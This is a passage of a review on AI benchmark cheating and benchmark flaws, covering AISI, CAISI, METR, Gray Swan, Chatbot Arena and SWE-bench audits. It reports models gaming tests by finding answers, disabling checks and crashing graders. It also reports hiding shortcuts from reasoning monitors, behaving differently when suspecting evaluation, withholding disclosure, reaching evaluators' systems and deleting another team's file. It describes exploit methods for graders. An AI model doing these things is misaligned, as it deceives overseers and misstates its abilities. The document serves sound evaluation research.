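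On Cybench, models passed by finding flags or solutions online in 0.3% of the logs. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up later versions of the code in 0.1% of the logs and disabled checks in 0.2%. The highest rate was 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit a particular security flaw. Some models crashed the server instead, and the grader accepted this. These figures count only cheating that led to a pass, and CAISI treats them as lower bounds.

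Kouremetis and colleagues also cite an April 2026 audit, *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*, in which Stein, Brown and colleagues found that models had cheated in 16 of the 464 successful Cybench runs they examined (3.4%).

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted attempts whether or not they worked. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which came out in July 2026, an AI monitor read transcripts of five models taking the institute's own hacking tests. Each test had rules about what was out of bounds, and no prompt encouraged cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

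- GPT-5.4: 14.1%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

If the runs were independent, each rate has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the three OpenAI models are too close to rank. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes scores, and to its knowledge no successful cheat has gone unnoticed in its published results. Its rates therefore measure how often models try to cheat and don't imply that its published scores are too high.

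In one case, AISI misconfigured a test, which made it impossible to pass. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. This was only one incident, but it resembles the ImpossibleBench results, in which models often cheated when they had no honest way to succeed.

### Why the rates differ

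The rates in the table below run from 0.1% to 76%, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

| Source | Rate | Counted | Out of | Tasks | Internet access | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 1% to 76% for GPT-5 under strict instructions | Passes | All tasks | Impossible programming tasks | Little help, as no honest solution exists | Every pass is a cheat |
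| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | 37.1% | Passes with any sign of cheating | Passes | 23 Cybench exercises | Yes, with a search tool | AI judge, program and person |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, baseline | 33.0% | Attempts | All runs | Same | Same | Same |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, severe | 8.5% | Attempts | All runs | Same | Same, but searching for solutions forbidden | Same |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues | 3.4% | Passes with cheating | Passes | Cybench | Yes, in at least some runs | Audit of transcripts |
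| Hamin and Edelman | 0.1% to 4.8% | Passes due to cheating | All logs | Hacking and programming | Yes, in at least some runs | AI search tool |
| AISI | 7.8% to 14.1% | Attempts | All runs | AISI's hacking tests | Yes, in at least some runs | AI monitor |

Reported cheating rates on Cybench are 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%. Part of the gap between the highest and lowest comes from their different denominators. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 78 of 210 baseline passes, or 37.1%, but those 78 were only 15% of all 506 baseline runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate of 0.3%. The definitions of cheating differed too. CAISI counted a run only if the model passed because it cheated, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass whose transcript contained a sign of cheating, even if the model's search turned up nothing useful. The models and rules also differed. Nobody has applied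 both definitions to the same transcripts, so it's impossible to tell how much each difference matters.

Differences in instructions probably explain much of the gap between the studies' cheating rates. Under the severe instructions, cheating appeared in 5.9% of passes, close to the 3.4% that Stein, Brown and colleagues found. AISI's tests also had rules, and its results for the three models in both studies are closer to those that Kouremetis and colleagues got with instructions against cheating. Opus 4.7, for example, attempted to cheat in 9.1% of AISI's runs. In the Cybench experiment, it did so in 43.5% of runs with the baseline instructions, 21.7% with the standard ones and 4.3% with the severe ones.

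How often models cheat also depends on the task. Kouremetis and colleagues cite 2025 work by METR in which models cheated in 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks but in more than 30% of runs on research engineering tasks. A single figure for how often a model cheats is therefore not very informative without a description of the tasks.

The studies also disagree about whether abler models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a clear relationship. AISI suggests that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, which would explain why equally capable models from different companies behave so differently.

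### One model with three scores

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Sol had, for example, found ways to see hidden tests and expected answers. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

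| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The rule for scoring cheated tasks can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, passes four by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 50% if the evaluator discards the four cheated tasks. Its time horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first rule, longer under the second and equal to their length under the third.

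None of these rules for scoring cheated runs is clearly right. Counting a cheated run as a success assumes that the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a failure assumes that it couldn't have. Opus 4.8's results on Cybench show that the second assumption can be very wrong. Discarding cheated runs is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could solve and tasks it couldn't, which is unlikely if models cheat most when they are stuck. Discarding runs also leaves less data on long tasks, where data are already scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection would take a person 16 hours or more, so a few cheated runs can change the estimate a lot.

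METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. This was a sensible way to avoid overreliance on a broken score, but it meant that an outside evaluator had to rely partly on scores from the company whose model it was evaluating.

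### What models admit

When AISI asked models about their own cheating, they didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of these answers may reflect honest misunderstanding, since the models often said that their action was allowed. Evaluators still can't use the answers to decide which runs to trust.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and evaluators can search this text for signs of cheating. But AISI found that the models it could check often wrote nothing about the cheating. Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for the cheating action, because it controls how much reasoning it writes. In other transcripts, a model's reasoning considered whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action.

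Models' written reasoning was more informative in Thaman's tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about the dangers of AI, cites Thaman's finding that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating episodes. But they often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving, so searching their reasoning for confessions would also miss many of these cases.

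AI monitors that read a model's actions do better, at least on simple tasks. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), an AI judge was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming puzzles, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. When Zhong and colleagues had monitors read transcripts of known cheating, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on large programs.

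Published cheating rates are too low when monitors miss cases. If a monitor catches a share s of all cheating attempts and raises no false alarms, the true rate is the observed rate divided by s. For example, if s is 0.65, an observed rate of 12.6% would mean a true rate of about 19%. AISI estimated how often its monitor missed known cases and describes its rates as lower bounds. However, the known cases may not include the cheating that is hardest to notice.

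Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who watched only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

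Penalizing actions can backfire in a similar way. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that if training penalizes only the cheating a monitor detects, the model still gains from the cheating the monitor misses. A monitor that works well early in training may therefore miss most of the cheating later on.

### Models that suspect a test

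A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model may have considered this without believing it, and many test scenarios are artificial enough to make the thought reasonable. The figure also doesn't show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

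If a model suspects that it is being tested, its good behavior in the test proves less. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 scenarios, and the model never misbehaves but voices suspicion in 96% of them. That leaves 40 runs without voiced suspicion. Since n clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, these 40 rule out only rates above roughly 7.5%. The model may also have been suspicious in some of the 40 without writing it down.

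In its own audits of model behavior, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't say it was in an evaluation, but cautioned that this is far from enough to settle whether the model thought it was in one. The caution seems right, given how often models cheat without writing about it.

Models in the Cybench experiment may have tried to cheat less often because they believed they were being watched. Attempts to cheat fell to 8.5% under the severe instructions, which said that somebody was monitoring the evaluation. But those instructions also listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, so the experiment can't show which part made the difference. Repeating it with the same rules but no mention of monitoring would help show whether the models were following the rules or trying not to get caught.

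### Whether the newest models cheat less

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat. TechRadar's headline was *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). The results came from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that specializes in them. The tracker's cheating benchmark tests 20 models on 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios take place in 11 environments and each is run several times.

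| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Most of these comparisons are between companies. They are good evidence that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than Grok 4.7 on these scenarios, but they can't show how much either company has improved. A few comparisons between models from the same company give more direct signs of progress. For example, Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

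Small differences near the top mean little, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. A model that cheats occasionally in many scenarios could therefore score nearly the same as one that cheats reliably in a single scenario.

Gray Swan also uses a broad definition of cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. That is a serious fault in an assistant, but it's different from searching for a test's answers. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% in AISI's tests with GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1% in Gray Swan's therefore doesn't show that OpenAI reduced cheating by more than 90%.

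The results are worth taking seriously because Gray Swan keeps the test items private and pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which could bias it, but the large differences between models would be hard to explain by bias alone.

A lower rate could also mean that models have become better at avoiding detection. METR raised this concern in discussing GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's misbehavior was fairly obvious, which METR found reassuring in one way because it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behavior. But METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying. The Gray Swan rates are consistent with both better concealment and real improvement. Real improvement seems likely to explain at least part of the difference, since clear rules also reduce cheating and developers have had more than a year to work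 on the problem.

Cheating may also persist where the rules are vague. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one Gray Swan tested, that a chess game would assess its own ability. A chess program was available, and Astra used it in all 20 games but never disclosed this in its final report. When Hoang added that "own ability" meant the model's own thinking, Astra didn't use the program in any of five games.

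Five games is a small sample, but the change is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The undisclosed help would have misled anyone who took the first 20 results as a measure of Astra's chess ability, even if the model had interpreted its instructions in good faith. A fair test of progress would give GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol the same private tasks, some with precise rules and some with vague ones, and have people check a sample of the runs that the monitor marked as clean.

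## Audits of leaderboards and benchmarks

A model can get a misleading score without any cheating on the test if the test is faulty or its developer can choose which results to publish. Auditors look for these problems by examining the tests and leaderboards.

One of the most detailed audits is of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Visitors enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. This isn't automated evaluation, but developers have the same reasons to game it, and the audit gives some idea of how much human graders protect a ranking.

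Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use for sports. Each AI model i has a strength πᵢ, and its chance of beating model j is

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The ratings follow the scale used in chess. A model that leads by 10 points should win about 51% of comparisons, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

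Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model at once, under code names, and published a score for only one. To identify the developers, they collected 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They attributed 27 versions to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. No academic lab seemed to have any.

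Models can be wrong about who made them. The figure of 27 may also not be typical, because Meta's launch came just after those three months. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the audit after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few comparisons.

To see how much private testing helps, researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, which is harder to explain by chance alone. The researchers also simulated private testing, but they report the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

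LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed these figures in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, arguing that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed that versions differ. LMArena estimates that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. The 11-point estimate is plausible if the versions are equally good, since the usual calculation for picking the highest-scoring of 50 gives about 14 points with 3,000 votes each.

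But real versions of a model differ, and a developer who picks the one that voters like best gains an advantage that will persist in new votes. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that this is only the model preferred by Arena's visitors, who are disproportionately software developers. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Whether picking the voters' favorite counts as gaming depends on how closely their tastes match those of other users, which neither side measured.

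In its first reply on social media, the operator stressed that Arena publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought this missed the main point, because a company can still test dozens of versions and hide all the scores but the highest. The public could also have learned something from the hidden scores about how well the company was doing.

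### Unequal access to data

Developers also collect data through private versions, since a developer that runs its own model sees every request the model receives. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of requests rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka.

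Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 41 models whose developers had released more than the weights received 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models had received 40.9%, and accused the researchers of leaving out models like Llama. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the researchers' figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%. LMArena also said that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that big companies have several of them.

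Past requests help a developer prepare for future ones because people repeat them. About 7% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To estimate how much such data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. They compared the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult requests from ArenaHard, a benchmark made from Arena conversations. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. The study's summary highlights the 112% relative increase from the first figure to the last.

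LMArena raised the serious objection that an AI judge, not human voters, graded the answers. ArenaHard's rankings usually agree closely with Arena's, but that agreement was found with ordinary models, and the null model also beat real models on an ArenaHard leaderboard. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps with similar requests when an AI judge does the grading, but it doesn't show how many points a developer would gain with human voters. The gain also seems to have been narrow, since scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

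### Llama 4 and Arena's new rules

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 provided a real example of a model tuned for voters. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Arena said that the version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to test the version that people could download. Anyone who chose Llama 4 for its rating would have got a different model from the one that was rated. The statement gives only Arena's side, but it is stronger evidence than a simulation because Arena had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem with its own leaderboard.

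Arena has since changed its rules but has adopted few of the changes that Singh and colleagues called urgent. The table compares their five recommendations with Arena's policy of April 30, 2026.

| Recommendation | Policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer sees private scores, and it can withdraw a version |
| Limit the number of private versions | No fixed limit |
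| Remove open and closed models in equal proportions | No such rule |
| Choose models for comparison more fairly | Usually equal chances, with more appearances for new and leading models |
| List all the models removed | A public list |

Arena also now labels a score preliminary if it collected the votes before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough new votes arrive. LMArena's May 2025 policy required this label only if a developer had tested more than ten models at once. A company that wants a score published shortly before a model's release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model. These rules should correct for lucky scores and prevent a repeat of the Llama 4 episode, but the public still can't see how many versions a developer tried. The 2025 policy also committed Arena to sharing all the votes behind the leaderboard, while the 2026 policy mentions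 only a fraction of its data.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real fixes to 12 open-source programs. A model receives a report of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch. Hidden tests, taken from the original fix, check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. Many tasks turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024.

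Companies soon quoted the new benchmark in most announcements of coding models. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. The benchmark also had a role in safety because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the company's threshold for medium risk from autonomous models. A test that rejected correct patches could therefore make a model look safer than it was.

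OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, it picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

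- 35.5% had tests that insisted on details of the original fix, such as the name of a function that the task never mentioned.
- 18.8% had tests for things the task hadn't asked for. One described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests covered three.
- 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to these difficult tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks. A model that failed only these 82 would score about 84%, so the best models had almost no room left for honest improvement.

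Models could still improve their scores by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned an option added in a later version of the software. The hidden tests required this option, but the task description didn't mention it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact task details for some tasks, and Google's model did so once when given only the task's ID number. This is strong evidence that the answers were in the models' training data. But OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added to its score.

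Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, tried to measure more directly whether models remembered a benchmark. They matched tasks from SWE-bench Verified with similar fixes to the same programs that were not in the benchmark. Two models read each description and guessed which files needed changing, without seeing the code. A model that remembered the benchmark should have done better on the benchmark's tasks. The researchers discarded any pair in which a description gave away the answer, leaving 100 pairs.

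GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the comparison fixes, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 64% and 57%. Both gaps suggest contamination, but neither is statistically reliable. The confidence interval for GPT-4.1's gap runs from −3 to 23 points. The comparison fixes also came from public projects, so the models may have seen those too. A model can evidently remember some tasks even when nobody can tell how much this raised its score.

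### Replacing and repairing the replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its 731 public tasks often require changes to several files and come with more detailed instructions. In eight months, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while a separate team of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation after five months.

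To score 80.3% on a benchmark where only about 70% of tasks are sound, even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes are easy to explain, because the engineers thought the tests for 9.4% of the tasks were too lax. The rest probably required lucky guesses or knowledge of the answer. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

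*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. That doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 30%, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The post's writer had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI announced its findings on both benchmarks without publishing its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks.

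Scale AI, the company that maintains SWE-Bench Pro, has since repaired it with another company, Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents looked for mismatches between instructions and tests, while 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking every task flagged in the final round of audits. When an engineer rewrote an unclear instruction, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original solved the task from the new text. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. If the tests were at fault, the team usually discarded the task, because changing a test to suit its instructions could change what the benchmark measured.

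They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original benchmark and more than twice OpenAI's estimate of the broken share. But for 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to files used in grading, such as a script that ran far more tests than necessary. Audits of the same benchmark can therefore produce very different headline figures even when their findings are largely consistent.

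Many of the remaining failures on the old version were evidently caused by flaws in the benchmark. On the repaired version, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and even Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest scorer of the 11 systems tested, solves 87.2%. In one task, the instructions implied that a program should list an app as "Sample.app", while the tests required "Sample". No model had solved this task in the team's earlier runs, but all five models the team tried solved it once the instructions mentioned the rule.

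The repaired benchmark is of little use for comparing the strongest models. Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are 0.3 points apart, a difference of two tasks. A harder set of 51 tasks separates weaker models well, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%, but still can't reliably rank the top four. All the tasks are also older than the models, so some of the high scores may come from memorized answers. Dan and colleagues blocked internet access during the test, which keeps models from looking up answers but doesn't rule out memorization.

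Some newer benchmarks seem to have fewer faults. *Veritas* (2026) reports that six of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accept a defective result, as do three of 70 in a related set of science tasks. The researchers counted a fault only after running a faulty answer through the real grader and seeing it pass. They also tested whether their AI auditor could distinguish a grader with no known defects from one with a deliberate defect. These methods are careful, but the counts include only confirmed faults, so the true numbers may be higher.

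### Benchmarks that a model could exploit

While the auditors of SWE-bench mostly checked whether honest answers were graded correctly, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, examined whether a dishonest answer could get full marks. Their tool, BenchJack, directs an AI coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list possible weaknesses and build a working exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's normal procedure and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

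Researchers tested BenchJack, a tool that looks for exploitable flaws in benchmarks, on ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It got near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task, and it reported 219 flaws in all. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are so varied that no single exploit worked on all of them.

Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. Three come from poor separation, where the model shares a working environment with the grader, can reach the answers, or has more permissions than it needs. Three come from misplaced trust, where the grader runs code that the model wrote, accepts results that the model could have altered, or passes text to an AI judge without guarding against instructions hidden in it. The other two are loose text matching and gaps in the scoring rules. Most flaws affected either one task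 or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to the danger, because one flaw in the shared grading system can matter more than dozens in individual tasks.

A benchmark can be exploitable without any model having exploited it. BenchJack had the benchmark's code and instructions to exploit it, whereas a model in an ordinary test usually has only the task. CAISI found successful cheating in well under 1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. But Wang and colleagues mention a real case in which the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench and took about a quarter of its correct answers from a project's stored history. If it couldn't have solved any of those tasks without that history, its score would otherwise have been about 61%.

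Yang and colleagues examined nine benchmarks from the leaderboard where Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues published their tests of agents. They checked whether answers could reach a model through training, through searches during the test, or through the test setup itself. They could not rule out any of these routes for any benchmark, but they confirmed leaks in only four, all through the test setup. Four is a minimum, because the records for most of the other benchmarks were too incomplete to tell.

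Wang and colleagues also had a second AI agent patch the flaws in each benchmark, and then ran BenchJack again. The original exploits almost always stopped working, but in six of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack soon found new exploits that worked on more than half as many tasks as the originals had. When the model and the grader share an environment, a patch can block one exploit but leave many others available, and the designers may have to rebuild the benchmark.

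The other four (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro) had better designs. After three rounds of attack and repair, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no working exploits, and a different attacker might still succeed. Even so, automated attacks seem to be a low-effort way to find the worst flaws before a benchmark is released.

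### A checklist and two reviews

A year earlier, people were finding similar problems by hand. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won conference awards. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from their own experience and published complaints, then applied it to ten of the benchmarks.

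The checklist separates task validity from outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if any model with the tested ability can succeed and no model can succeed without using that ability. It has outcome validity if the grader passes a model exactly when the model has succeeded. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

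In τ-bench, for example, an agent deals with airline customers. Some ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking alone. Such requests made up 38% of the airline tasks, so a program that did nothing scored 38% and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. The grader checked the database correctly, but leaving a booking unchanged isn't evidence that an agent understands the rules.

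Benchmark errors can raise or lower models' scores. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because it tested them on too narrow a range of inputs. In OSWorld, where models operate a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section had broken because real websites had changed since the benchmark came out. This lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 points.

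Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to improve the hacking benchmark CVE-Bench. One of its graders had counted a certain attack as successful whenever there was a sign that the model had tried it. Fixing this and a second fault reduced the overestimate of performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. But one round of repairs may not be enough, because CAISI later found its highest rate of cheating on its own version of CVE-Bench.

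Measuring how common such faults are takes a larger sample than ten popular benchmarks. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. They recorded what each benchmark claimed to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so most gave readers no way to tell a real lead from luck. Around half of the benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining them clearly. The reviewers worked from the published papers and did not rerun the tests. A vague definition is a good reason to doubt that a benchmark measures what its name suggests, but its scores may still be correct.

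*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies from the previous ten years that discuss the shortcomings of benchmarks. The complaints include biased data, poor documentation, contamination, commercial incentives, and testing a model once, on text alone, when people use it repeatedly and alongside other software. Because the review set out to collect criticism, it can't show how many benchmarks have each fault. It is more useful as a guide to what an audit might overlook. For instance, a BenchJack audit could find a benchmark secure even if its tasks had nothing to do with the work customers want done.

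### From a flaw to a ranking

Finding a flaw in a benchmark doesn't show how fixing it would change the ranking of models. Suppose two models fail all 82 flawed tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. Removing those tasks would raise both scores and leave the order unchanged. But if one model passes half of them because it has memorized the original fixes, it gains 8.2 points over the other, which is more than the best score rose in the six months before OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

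An auditor who has the models' answers can regrade them. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found incorrect patches passing the tests on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Regrading showed that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong. A fairly small flaw could affect so many positions because the leading models had similar scores.

If a flaw changes how a model behaves, the auditor has to run the test again. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the original solution from the internet on 351 of the tasks it passed. When they blocked the site it had copied from and repeated the test, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The loss of 114 tasks equals almost 16 percentage points, although some of it may have come from ordinary variation between runs. Opus 5, by contrast, contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of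 its runs when the internet was available. The same flaw had apparently inflated one model's score a great deal and hardly affected the other's, so no fixed correction would have worked for both.

Even on a repaired benchmark, the test setup affects how models rank. Dan and colleagues tested Inkling, an open model, with three sets of tools. It solved 84.1% of the tasks with one set, which would place it below Haiku 5.5, and 91.6% with another, which would place it above.

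## Test scores compared with results in use

Repairing a benchmark makes its scores more accurate, but even an accurate score may not show how useful a model will be. To find out, researchers have to compare the score with a result people wanted from the model, such as code that a software project would accept or a sound decision about when to see a doctor. Few have done this, because it takes far more human work than running a test.

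### Patches that passed the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison of this kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects that had each taken the projects' own programmers between 20 minutes and four hours. METR ran the code against tests that the original programmers had written and the model couldn't see, and the model passed 38% of the time. Staff at METR then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that the projects could accept none of them without substantial extra work.

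Only four of those 15 attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't properly do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one acceptable, about a third of the time the average task had originally taken.

Four passing patches are too few to estimate how often projects would accept such patches. Even if projects would accept half of them, all four in a sample this size would be unacceptable about 6% of the time. The reviewers also didn't maintain the projects they were judging, and both projects have stricter standards than most software.

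METR (2026) addressed most of these weaknesses in a follow-up study in March 2026. It recruited four programmers who maintain three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or asked for changes.

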